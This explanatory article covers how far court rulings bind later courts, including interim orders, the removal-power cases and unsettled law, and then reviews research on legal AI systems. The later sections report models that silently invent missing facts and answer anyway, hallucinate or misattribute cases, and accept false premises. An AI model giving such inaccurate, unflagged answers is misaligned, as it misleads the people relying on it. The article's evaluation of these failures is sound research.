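A federal appeals court decision with a clear majority can also fail to bind later panels if the judges mark the opinion as unpublished, as they do with most of their opinions. Unpublished opinions are available online, and a federal rule lets lawyers cite those issued since 2007, but in most circuits later panels may treat them only as persuasive. In *Plumley v. Austin* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to review an unpublished Fourth Circuit ruling in favor of a West Virginia prisoner. The appeals judges had heard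 argument and written at length, and one had dissented. Justice Thomas, who wanted to hear the case, could think of no reason to leave such an opinion unpublished except to avoid making law for the circuit.

| Outcome | What it settles for the parties | What it binds other courts to | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of review | The judgment below stands | Nothing new | *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026) |
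| Dismissal as improvidently granted | The judgment below stands | Nothing new | *Labcorp v. Davis* (2025) |
| Affirmance by an equally divided court | The judgment below stands | Nothing new | The St. Isidore case (2025) |
| Grant, vacate and remand | The judgment below is gone, and the lower court must decide again | Nothing, and the vacated ruling no longer binds anyone | Stutzman's case (2018) |
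| Summary affirmance | The judgment below stands, on the merits | The result, on the precise issues the Court had to decide | The Pennsylvania ruling discussed in *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977) |
| Decision with no majority opinion | The result is final | The narrowest ground that supports the result, if there is one | *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), as read in *Marks* |
| Unpublished appellate opinion | The result is final unless a higher court changes it | Usually nothing, though courts may find it persuasive | The Fourth Circuit's ruling in *Plumley v. Austin* |
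| Interim order | What each side may do while the case continues | Disputed | *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025) |

### Interim orders

An interim order governs what happens while a lawsuit continues. A trial court may issue a preliminary injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something until the case ends, and a higher court may then stay (suspend) the injunction. A judge considering a stay asks whether the applicant is likely to win in the end, whether the applicant will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. In the Supreme Court's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito described a ruling on interim relief as "only a predictive—not a final—decision", in a passage that three other justices joined.

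The justices usually decide such requests on short briefs without hearing argument, and they often give no reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) cites a count of 30 requests from the second Trump administration between January 20 and November 6, 2025, of which the Court granted 24. The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in sixteen years.

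An interim order can settle a matter permanently in practice. Howe's *An interim docket with long-term effects* describes a one-sentence order that let California use a new congressional map intended to add five Democratic seats. The lawsuit against the map could continue, but a later ruling would not undo an election that California had already held using that map.

Courts disagree about whether an interim order in one case tells them how to decide another. Justice Alito said in a 2021 speech that "a ruling on an emergency application is not a precedent". Vladeck's *Emergency Orders as Precedents* points out that the Supreme Court had already treated such a ruling as precedent. In February 2021, the Court blocked California's limits on indoor worship during the pandemic without a majority opinion. It then faulted the Ninth Circuit for not blocking a California county's different restrictions,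 saying the earlier order had "clearly dictated" the outcome. It also used GVRs, which vacate a ruling and send the case back, to make other courts reconsider their rulings in light of the February order.

The Court came closest to explaining its position in *Trump v. Boyle*, on July 23, 2025. President Trump had fired three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and a trial judge had reinstated them. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the justices had let him keep a fired member of the National Labor Relations Board out of office while her lawsuit continued. They now ruled that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the new case. The justices wrote that interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

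"Equitable discretion" is a judge's freedom to weigh the harms on each side when deciding whether to order or suspend something. In *Wilcox*, the Court found that the government would suffer more if a fired official kept exercising power than a wrongly fired official would suffer from being kept out of the job. The Court applied the same comparison in *Boyle* because the two agencies exercise executive power in a similar way and the cases did not differ "in any pertinent respect". On its wording, *Boyle* governs how judges weigh harms while a lawsuit is pending and leaves them to decide who should finally win.

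Justice Neil Gorsuch went further the following month, in a case about research grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had canceled hundreds of them, and a trial judge had ordered the agency to restore them. In an earlier interim order about teacher-training grants, the Court had indicated that claims of this kind probably belonged in a court that specializes in money claims against the government. The Court now suspended most of the trial judge's ruling. Gorsuch accused the judge of defying the earlier order and wrote that a decision's reasoning "carries precedential weight in future cases", whatever stage of the lawsuit it comes from. Only Kavanaugh joined him, so lower courts have a majority behind the cautious sentence in *Boyle* but not behind Gorsuch's much broader one.

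### Can judges follow an order that gives no reasons?

Vladeck objects that lower courts can't tell which cases are alike if the justices don't explain themselves. Suppose the Court suspends, without giving reasons, an injunction against a funding cut. The justices may have thought that the plaintiffs had no injury that entitled them to sue, that they had sued in the wrong court, or that the cut was legal. The plaintiff in the next case might easily show an injury but have no chance if the justices thought such cuts were legal. *Boyle* is one of his examples. Both lower courts had discussed *Wilcox* and given plausible reasons for distinguishing it. The trial judge had even relied on *Wilcox* when he denied the commissioners a preliminary injunction, before ruling for them at the end of the case.

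McFadden and Kapoor, in *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket*, defend the precedential force of these orders. McFadden is a federal trial judge in Washington and Kapoor an official in the Justice Department, which has won most of the recent requests. They sort the Court's emergency decisions into three groups:

- If the Court grants a request and a majority supports an opinion, the opinion binds lower courts.
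- If the Court grants a request without a majority opinion, the order resembles a summary affirmance. It is precedent only for the findings the Court had to make in order to grant the request.
- If the Court denies a request without explanation, the denial generally carries no weight in other cases.

Much of their case rests on what judges already do. The Court has cited its emergency opinions as "our precedent" in full decisions, and several courts of appeals treated its pandemic rulings on worship as binding. By their count, 490 cases have cited *Purcell v. Gonzalez*, a 2006 emergency opinion about late changes to election rules. They are responding to the law professor Bert Huang, who compares an emergency ruling to a draft opinion because the Court has necessarily made only a "temporary, revisable guess" about the law.

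Vladeck accepts that legal analysis in a majority opinion can be precedent, even in an emergency case, so his dispute with McFadden and Kapoor is about orders with little or no reasoning. Their comparison of these orders with summary affirmances weakens their case. The Court has to reject every argument for overturning a judgment before affirming it, but it can suspend an injunction after finding just one argument that will probably succeed. In Vladeck's funding example, any of the three reasons would have been enough, so the Court did not necessarily adopt any particular one. Under McFadden and Kapoor's own test, such an order binds other courts to very little beyond the Court's view of the harms, which is roughly what the Court carried over from *Wilcox* to *Boyle*.

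McFadden and Kapoor also report that, outside death penalty cases, the Court's stays have predicted its final decision almost every time. Lawyers therefore have good reason to pay attention to stays, but that record doesn't make them binding, just as the hints about same-sex marriage didn't bind Judge Sutton. The final decision can also go the other way. In February 2022, the Court let Alabama use a congressional map that a lower court had blocked, and Kavanaugh wrote that the stay was not a decision on the merits. In June 2023, the Court ruled against Alabama, with Kavanaugh in the majority.

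### The dispute in 2026

In March 2026, more than 175 former federal and state judges asked the Supreme Court not to treat its unexplained emergency orders as binding in other cases, according to *Stare decisis amicus brief* (2026). A month later, the full Fourth Circuit split over the same issue. Unions and other groups had sued to stop the Social Security Administration from giving sensitive personal data to staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. A trial judge had issued a preliminary injunction, which the Supreme Court then suspended.

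The court of appeals vacated the injunction, but its judges disagreed about why. The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat...* (2026) reproduces parts of the 88 pages they wrote. Judge Toby Heytens, who announced the decision, relied mainly on the possibility of a remedy later in the lawsuit, such as money damages. He called the Supreme Court's stay "the elephant in the room" because it left the injunction unable to protect anyone. Judge Julius Richardson and five colleagues thought the stay decided the matter, since the justices had already answered the interim question "in this very case". Judge James Wynn and four others accused them of confusing temporary relief with lawmaking by treating *Boyle* as precedent. Neither group was a majority of the fifteen judges who took part.

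Richardson had a stronger argument than a judge would have in an unrelated lawsuit, because the Supreme Court had ruled on the same injunction that was before him. Cases about Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States, raised the harder question of how much such a ruling counts in a different lawsuit. In 2025 the Court twice let the government end this status for Venezuelans, but other judges kept protecting people from Syria, Haiti and elsewhere. The government relied on the two Venezuelan orders when it asked the D.C. Circuit (2026) to suspend a ruling that protected Haitians. The panel refused, partly because the government had not named a concrete harm from leaving things as they were.

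The Supreme Court decided the Syrian and Haitian cases in *Mullin v. Doe* on June 25, 2026. Alito noted in his opinion that lower courts "have continued to block" the government despite the two stays, but he did not say that the stays bound them. The Court ruled for the government on other grounds, so the dispute over interim orders remains open.

*Mullin* is a good test of careful reading because its statements differ in legal force. The Court held that the statute bars judges from reviewing non-constitutional claims about these terminations. Lower courts must follow that holding, even though it came in an appeal about interim relief. The majority found only that the Haitians were unlikely to succeed on their claim of racial discrimination. Alito's remarks describing interim rulings as predictions had four of nine votes, so they are not the opinion of the Court.

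### *Humphrey's Executor*, date by date

The removal-power cases show how quickly a statement of the law can become inaccurate. On the morning of May 22, 2025, *Humphrey's Executor* was binding precedent, and the D.C. Circuit had relied on it to keep Gwynne Wilcox on the NLRB. That day the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement. It said the government was likely to show that the NLRB exercises "considerable executive power", which would put the board outside what remained of *Humphrey's*, but it left the final decision for later. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* correctly reports that the Court had not overturned *Humphrey's* and had set the Federal Reserve apart, but the headline omits that the order was temporary.

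After *Boyle*, a judge had a reason to keep other fired commissioners out of office during their lawsuits, but *Humphrey's* still governed who should win. On September 2 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the order that kept Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in her post. The court reasoned that the 1935 decision in *Humphrey's* applied directly to her because William Humphrey had also been a member of the FTC, whatever *Wilcox* implied about the NLRB.

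The Supreme Court suspended the lower court's order on September 22. It also took the case without waiting for the court of appeals to finish, and asked the parties to argue whether it should overrule *Humphrey's*. By contrast, it deferred the government's request to remove Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook until after argument in January 2026, according to Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)*.

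| As of | Accurate | Overstated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 22, 2025 (*Wilcox*) | The president may keep a fired NLRB member out of office while she sues. *Humphrey's Executor* is still binding, though the Court has signaled that it may not cover her agency. | The Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies. |
| July 23, 2025 (*Boyle*) | Judges deciding whether to reinstate a fired official during a lawsuit should follow *Wilcox* in similar cases. *Humphrey's Executor* has not been overruled. | *Humphrey's Executor* is no longer good law. |
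| September 22, 2025 (stay in *Slaughter*) | The Supreme Court will consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Slaughter is out of office in the meantime. | The Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's firing. |
| June 29, 2026 (decision in *Slaughter*) | The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The president may fire FTC commissioners without cause. | The president may fire any federal official without cause. |

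The last row should be read with care because the Supreme Court decided only the FTC's case. It placed the agency's powers "well within the heartland" of executive power but declined to define where that power ends. It expressly left open the position of bodies such as the Tax Court, which decide cases but aren't part of the regular federal judiciary. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection against being fired without cause.

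Dozens of other boards and commissions have removal protections similar to the one the Court struck down. The Congressional Research Service says these protections are on "precarious legal footing" and concludes that the members of such bodies "likely" now serve at the president's pleasure. That prediction is strong for the NLRB, which has the same kinds of powers as the FTC. But the Court did not rule on the NLRB in *Slaughter*, so an accurate summary of the decision would keep the word "likely".

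## What makes law unsettled

A legal question is unsettled when the authorities in force give no single agreed answer. One example is whether the president may fire Tax Court judges without cause. A question can be unsettled for several reasons, and sometimes a particular judge still has a clear rule to follow.

### Five kinds of open question

Some legal questions are open because no court has decided them. One example, at issue in Jason Allen's lawsuit over his Midjourney picture, is whether someone who steers an image generator with prompts is the author of the result. The Copyright Office has published its view, but since *Loper Bright* a judge does not have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

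Other questions are open because of a circuit split, like the one that *Ames* ended. A more recent example is *Hargrove v. Healy*, which concerns the time credits that federal prisoners can earn under the First Step Act. SCOTUSGate's *Amicus Watch* labeled the case a circuit split while the petition was pending in early 2026.

Judges can also agree on the wording of a standard and disagree about what meets it. Immigration officers held Keisy G.M., a lawful permanent resident from the Dominican Republic, for 21 months without a bond hearing, according to the advocacy group Alliance for Justice. The Second Circuit held that the Constitution required the government to justify detention that long with clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court took the case, *Genalo v. Black*, to consider whether detention can become so "unreasonably prolonged" that the detainee has a right to a bond hearing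 (Lucas, 2026, *Supreme Court Announces 1st Arguments for October Term*). The justices could decide that no such right exists. If they recognize the right without naming a number of months, lawyers will still disagree about someone held for seven months. The justices also asked whether the case is moot because G.M. has been free since 2022, so they may end it without deciding either point.

A precedent can remain binding while the Supreme Court signals that it may overrule it. *Humphrey's Executor* was in that position for about a year before the Court overruled it. Someone who asked in January 2026 whether the president could fire an FTC commissioner without cause needed to know that the precedent forbade it and that the Court was considering whether to overrule the precedent.

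Finally, a new statute or program may be in force while someone challenges it. Colorado's Universal Preschool Program bars participating schools from considering the sexual orientation or gender identity of children and their parents in admissions. Catholic schools that would not comply sued, and the Tenth Circuit ruled against them. On April 20, the Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, but only on the first two questions in the petition, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Grants Review on When Religious Schools Can Be Excluded* (2026). Older laws can become doubtful in the same way. The law firm Dorsey (2026) reports that on June 30 the justices agreed to hear challenges to bans on AR-15-style rifles in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois.

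A trial judge in Colorado can apply the Tenth Circuit's ruling on preschools today, but no judge has a comparable rule for Allen's picture. A claim that the law is unsettled therefore needs a place and a date. In early 2024, the question in *Ames* was settled in Ohio but unsettled in New York and nationally.

### Three sources of doubt

A chatbot may hedge its answer to a legal question because the law has no agreed answer, or because the law is clear but the user left out a fact that decides the case. It may also hedge because the model lacks the relevant legal information, even though the user supplied every necessary fact. The hedge can read the same in all three cases, but the user needs an account of the disagreement in the first, a question about the missing fact in the second, and better research in the third.

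A thought experiment separates these. If an expert who knew all the facts and had read every relevant authority would still be unsure, the law is open. If that expert would be sure, but could not answer from only the facts in the user's message, the user left out something that matters. If the expert could answer from those facts alone, the doubt comes from the model.

A legal question is open if equally well-informed experts would disagree about what the law is now. Uncertainty about whether the law will change doesn't make a question open. In January 2026, an expert could be certain that *Humphrey's Executor* was binding and have no idea whether it would last the year. One expert's confidence also isn't enough to settle a question. Judge Sutton was confident that the marriage bans were valid, and judges in other circuits were confident that they weren't.

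Three sample questions show how the test works.

- **Does the "undue burden" test from *Casey* still control challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026?** This question appears in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), which gives "Yes" as an example of a model's default output. An expert would answer no, because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. The user has left out nothing that matters, so the mistake is the model's. Abortion is so contested that a hedge might look prudent, but a reply that the law is unsettled would also be wrong.
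- **An airline refused to compensate me for a delay, so what should I do?** Taranukhin (2026), in *Strategic Information Gathering in Legal AI*, shows an answer that suggests citing Canada's air passenger regulations "if applicable". An expert who knew the route, the length of the delay and its cause could usually tell whether the passenger has a claim. The message contains none of these, so the model should ask for them.
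- **Does the EU's AI Act prohibit a system that infers people's race from their faces, if its maker sells it to the police?** Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found that models split evenly on a detailed version of this question. Commentators on the Act also disagree about the exception that decides it, so the law is open.

Vernie and Grabmair had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, then used software to search for situations in which two trees gave different results. In the police example, four models' trees prohibited the system and four allowed it. They differed over an exception in the Act that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric data and law enforcement. The four that allowed the system treated any law enforcement use as exempt, while the other four also required the police to have acquired the data lawfully.

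Disagreement between models doesn't prove that the law is open. In a question about a gym contract, one model's tree gave a different result from two others because it wrongly required two conditions where either was enough. Two of the three trees also shared a different mistake, which comparing those two could not reveal. Someone who knows the law still has to check both what the models disagree about and what they agree on.

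### When the user leaves out a fact

*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models notice that a legal question lacks a fact that matters. It has 58 base questions and 144 versions with something missing, for a total of 202. The questions cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, and practicing attorneys annotated them. The benchmark sorts the missing elements into eight categories and three structural types, "switch", "gating" and "fatal prerequisite". The names suggest that a switch is a fact that changes which rule applies (such as the state where a tenant lives), a gating fact determines whether a rule applies at all, and a fatal prerequisite is something without which the claim fails (such as filing on time).

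The test of ten leading models measured how well they identified the missing elements. Recall (R) is the share of the missing elements that a model names, and precision (P) is the share of the elements it names that really are missing. The F2 score combines the two and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The median recall was 0.44, and no model scored above 0.46. A model would score about 0.45 if it named 44% of the missing elements and about half of the elements it named were actually missing. Some models hedged whether or not anything was missing, while others made up the missing fact and answered without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly. A hedge from one of these models is therefore poor evidence that the law is unsettled, or even that the user left something out.

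Models often make unstated assumptions outside law too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a test by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in omitted details and went ahead 41.1% of the time. It also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer.

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, April 2026) studied the same problem in unemployment benefits. The researchers worked with Colorado's labor department and used its training materials to write 250 questions. In 56% of these, they deliberately left out facts an official would need, so the right answer was "inconclusive". They gave four AI systems the relevant statutes and official guidance. With complete facts, the systems were right 84% to 90% of the time. When facts were missing, they recognized this in only 15% of cases on average,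 ranging from 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM to 30% for GPT 5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact.

Telling the models to withhold a decision when information was missing helped, but it also made some of them too cautious. GPT 5.2 rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases and fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. Afane and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into steps, a method they call SPEC:

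1. One copy of the model extracts a checklist of legal requirements from the state's guidance.
2. A second compares each requirement with the facts and marks those that the facts do not address.
3. A third reviews this work. If an important gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts it needs.

SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. Without SPEC, the same model had spotted only 8% of the incomplete cases. It could evidently find most of the gaps when instructed to look for them before deciding. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study, but the *InsufficiencyBench* results from August suggest that the problem remained.

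A checklist doesn't settle open legal questions. In one of the study's examples, a worker quit after their employer cut their pay from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the job usually paid $32 to $38. The worker qualifies for benefits on this ground only if the pay cut was "unreasonable" and they objected to it. The description doesn't mention an objection, so an official can ask about that, and can also find out whether the employer cut everyone's pay and how the business was doing. Two officials who know all of this may still disagree about whether the cut was unreasonable.

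Afane and colleagues define a gap as a legal requirement that the available facts do not adequately support, and their system decides once no important gaps remain. They treat uncertainty about what a rule means as a separate problem, so the system could give a firm answer on the pay cut even if experts would disagree.

### Does an open question have a right answer?

When experts who know everything relevant still disagree, one of them may be right. Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether that is possible, and their views imply different things about what a truthful answer to an open question would be.

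The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that no legal rule settles every case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because its drafters never thought about toy cars and so never decided whether peace in the park mattered more than the children's fun. Hart calls this feature of rules "open texture". He thought more careful drafting could reduce it but never eliminate it, since nobody can foresee every case. A judge who rules on the toy car can give good reasons, but the ruling is "in effect a choice". Until a court rules, Hart writes, people "can only predict how courts will decide".

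Hart thought most cases fall clearly inside or outside a rule. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, doubted that a rule's words alone could make even those cases clear. His counterexample was a working military truck that people want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep it out. Schauer (2008) recounts the debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*.

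Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard cases usually have a right answer. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is divided about whether that makes it sacrilegious. Dworkin argues that this division doesn't show that the question has no answer, just as historians' disagreement about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower doesn't show that there is no fact about whether he did.

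A critic can object that evidence might settle the question about Richard, while the judge in Tom and Tim's case may already know every relevant fact. Dworkin replies that a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. *David Copperfield* doesn't mention whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, but readers can debate it by asking which hypothesis better explains what David does later. Dworkin thinks lawyers do something similar. On his account, a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than its opposite. That justification has to fit past decisions and be morally sound. Dworkin accepts that ties are possible but thinks they must be "extremely rare" in Britain and the United States because so much law is already settled there.

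Dworkin's argument refutes the claim that disagreement proves there is no answer. Whether answers exist as often as he thinks depends on whether one moral theory can be better than another, which he assumes in this essay without trying to prove. Hart was not persuaded. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* recounts that in a postscript published in 1994, after his death, he still wrote of "legally unregulated cases" in which judges make new law.

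Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, took a more practical view in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He pictures a "bad man" who cares nothing for morality but wants to stay out of jail, and so wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes writes that "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" are what he means by the law. On this view, a probability can be a complete answer to a legal question.

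Hart objected that people also use rules to guide and criticize conduct. He compared a judge to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's decision is final, but players who keep their own tally are applying the scoring rule, not predicting what the scorer will write down. *Slaughter* supports Hart's point because the appeals judges applied *Humphrey's Executor* instead of predicting its end. A prediction in Holmes's sense also needs to name the court and the date, since Slaughter won in the lower courts and lost in the Supreme Court.

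The table applies the three views to Allen's lawsuit.

| View | What makes a legal answer true | A truthful answer about whether Allen can copyright his picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hart | Existing rules, as far as they reach | If the existing rules do not cover images made this way, the law has no answer yet, and a court will have to choose. |
| Dworkin | The best justification of the settled law | There is probably a right answer. One side seems to have the better argument, but competent lawyers disagree. |
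| Holmes | What the courts will do | The trial court in Colorado will probably rule for one side, with an estimate of how likely that is. |

A chatbot can say "no court has settled this" without choosing between these philosophers, because the statement is true on all three views. Dworkin would reject the claim that "there is no right answer," and that claim needs an argument. The chatbot can also recommend one reading or estimate the chance that a court will adopt it, as long as it presents neither as established law.

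### Could a better model settle the question?

*When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Veiga, workshop paper, July 2026) takes a position close to Hart's. It examines three treaties that govern genetic material from the sea: the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Nagoya Protocol and the BBNJ Agreement, which covers waters beyond national jurisdiction. The paper argues that when treaties impose overlapping but incompatible requirements on the same activity, the uncertainty lies in the law itself, so better training data could not remove it.

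In their example, researchers collect marine organisms from a coastal state's waters and from the sea beyond, relying on an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. A company later develops a product from the data. The Nagoya Protocol requires countries to ensure that communities share in the benefits from their knowledge, but it doesn't cover knowledge about organisms from beyond national jurisdiction. The BBNJ Agreement covers those waters, but it doesn't settle how its benefit-sharing rules relate to the Nagoya Protocol's. If this reading of the agreements is right, the question is open, because even an expert with all the facts would be unsure of the answer.

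The paper's experiment doesn't test this claim. Nanda and colleagues had four models search 377 treaty provisions for those relevant to 15 legal questions. The best model had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.53, so it missed almost half of the relevant provisions. These omissions are failures of the model, and better models can reduce them. Many of the missed provisions were in areas where the treaties interact in complicated ways. A system that misses them could report a conflict that another clause resolves, or overlook a real one. Some questions that a weak model reports as open may therefore be settled.

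Dworkin would add that legal interpretation starts with conflicting materials. Nanda and colleagues partly agree, writing that lawyers derive consistent results from inconsistent rules by reasoning with principles. But they think this work belongs to human legal actors. Their argument would hold even if a model could reason as well as any judge, because it is about who should decide.

A narrower version of their claim is correct. However well a model reasons, its answer has no legal authority. A better model could argue persuasively about how the treaties fit together, but only states, courts or other bodies with authority over the treaties could settle the matter.

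Nanda and colleagues propose that legal AI systems should be able to give three kinds of output:

- A definite answer, when the provisions clearly support one. For example, the BBNJ Agreement requires its parties to ensure notification of a central clearing house before anyone collects organisms.
- A structured account of competing obligations, when treaties point in different directions, with a clear statement that the law is contested. The question about traditional knowledge would get this output.
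- An acknowledgment that the answer may be incomplete, when the system may have missed relevant provisions.

To help a system choose between legal provisions, experts first record who owes what to whom under each one. Software can then look for parties with incompatible duties. This could catch conflicts between treaties but would probably miss a dispute about a vague standard such as "unreasonably prolonged", where the doubt comes from a single phrase.

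The proposal doesn't include an output for cases where a fact is missing. If a user doesn't mention where the researchers collected the organisms, the system should prompt the user for the location, because it determines which treaties apply. The system should also be selective about when it warns that an answer may be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues suggest checking whether the system has retrieved every provision that the retrieved ones refer to, which would give users a specific reason to doubt an answer. They also suggest presenting all results as possibly incomplete, which would be accurate but wouldn't help users tell which answers to check.

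## Legal hallucination: what it is and how often it happens

Researchers call a model's false statement about the law a legal hallucination. The best-known kind is the invented case, as in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The term also covers false statements about real cases, which include many of the mistakes people make about unsettled law. For example, a report that the Supreme Court ruled against Stephen Thaler in March 2026 has the right case and date but is false, because the Court only declined to review his case.

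### What counts as a hallucination

Magesh and colleagues judge each answer on correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if it is relevant and everything in it is true, including statements that don't affect the conclusion. A correct answer is grounded if it cites sources that support its main claims. It is ungrounded if it cites no source for those claims, and misgrounded if it cites a source that doesn't support them or doesn't apply.

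An answer is accurate if it is correct and grounded, and a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and correct answers without sources count as incomplete, because they don't mislead the user but do leave them with more work.

The table applies these labels to possible answers to the question, "According to the D.C. Circuit, can a picture whose only author is a machine be copyrighted?"

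| Possible answer | Label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No. The D.C. Circuit held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the author must be human. | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| No, the author must be human. | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, the author must be human, as *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) held. | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| No. The D.C. Circuit held this in *Thaler*, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2026. | Incorrect | Hallucination |
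| Yes. | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| Please try a different question. | Refusal | Incomplete |

The fourth answer reaches the right conclusion, names the right case, and cites only real cases. It is still a hallucination under this definition because the Supreme Court only declined to hear Thaler's appeal, and the answer reports that denial of review as a ruling.

Companies that sell legal research tools have used narrower definitions of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. When they asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it described *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a real citation but an opinion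 written by someone else.

A real citation attached to a false claim can do more harm than an invented case. A lawyer can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but to discover that a real case doesn't support a claim, they have to read it, work out what the court held and compare that with the answer. A reader who sees a working link may also assume that this check is unnecessary.

Computer scientists often use "grounded" in a weaker sense, for an answer that is faithful to the documents the system retrieved. An accurate summary of an opinion from the wrong state would be grounded in that sense. Magesh and colleagues call such a summary misgrounded, because it doesn't give the law that applies to the user.

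Graders can mark an answer incorrect only if they know the right answer. If a chatbot says courts have recognized Jason Allen's copyright in his Midjourney picture, a grader can mark that as false, but an argument that Allen has the better case can't be graded this way because the law is unsettled. The main studies of legal hallucination therefore mostly use questions with known answers, so they test whether models get settled law right more than whether they recognize unsettled law.

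### What models absorbed from training

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran the first large test of legal hallucination. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and wrote 14 kinds of question about them, ranging from whether a case exists to what it held. They sent more than 200,000 queries to each of four general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but many articles still cite them.

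The researchers could compare the answers with existing databases for nine kinds of question. On these, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The January 2024 preprint reported 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2, and Magesh and colleagues later gave the range as 58% to 82%.

No database records the right answer to a question such as "What is the central holding of this case?" For the five kinds of question like this, the researchers used a different method:

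1. They asked the model the same question twice, with a setting that lets its answers vary.
2. They had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other.
3. If they did, at least one had to be false, so the researchers counted a hallucination.

GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding in 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases, in samples of 100 each. These figures are a minimum for how often it hallucinates, because a model can repeat the same mistake without contradicting itself.

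The method cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, and this limitation is most serious for procedural outcomes. When the researchers asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 contradicted itself only 8% of the time, by far its lowest rate on these five tasks. It was consistent because it tended to answer that the litigation had ended there. That answer is wrong in many cases, since the justices often send a case back to the lower courts, as they did with Marlean Ames's.

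GPT-4 also often got wrong whether a court had affirmed or reversed the decision below. It erred on 40% of Supreme Court cases and 49% of appeals court cases, when guessing would be wrong about half the time.

Another task tested whether models knew how precedents relate. The researchers took 5,000 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later case cites the earlier one, and used Shepard's, a commercial citator, to label each pair as agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4's error rate was 46%, PaLM 2's was 47%, and GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's were 50%. Showing the models a few worked examples first helped only slightly. None of them could reliably tell whether one decision had followed or departed from another, which is much of what a lawyer needs to know to judge whether a question is settled.

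### Questions with a false premise

People who are new to a legal subject often build a mistake into their question. To test how models respond to such questions, Dahl and colleagues asked them for the year the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. They also asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented. They counted any answer that accepted the mistake as a hallucination.

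| Model | Gave a year for an overruling that never happened | Described a Supreme Court dissent that did not exist | Described an appeals court dissent that did not exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 34% | 41% |
| PaLM 2 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 0% | 2% |

Llama 2's excellent scores are misleading because it often rejected the question by wrongly denying that the case or the judge existed. The researchers counted these answers as successes in this task and caught the underlying error in other tasks. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate because it often rejects questions, even when its reasons are false.

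Magesh and colleagues included 22 false-premise questions in their own test, and a slightly later version of GPT-4 did much better, hallucinating on only two. The two sets of questions differ, though. Ten of the 22 asked for a case supporting an absurd claim, such as that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. A model can reject that claim without having seen any particular case. A plausible claim about an obscure decision, such as that the Supreme Court overruled it, is much harder to reject. A question that assumes the Court "upheld" a ruling it had merely declined to review is of that harder kind.

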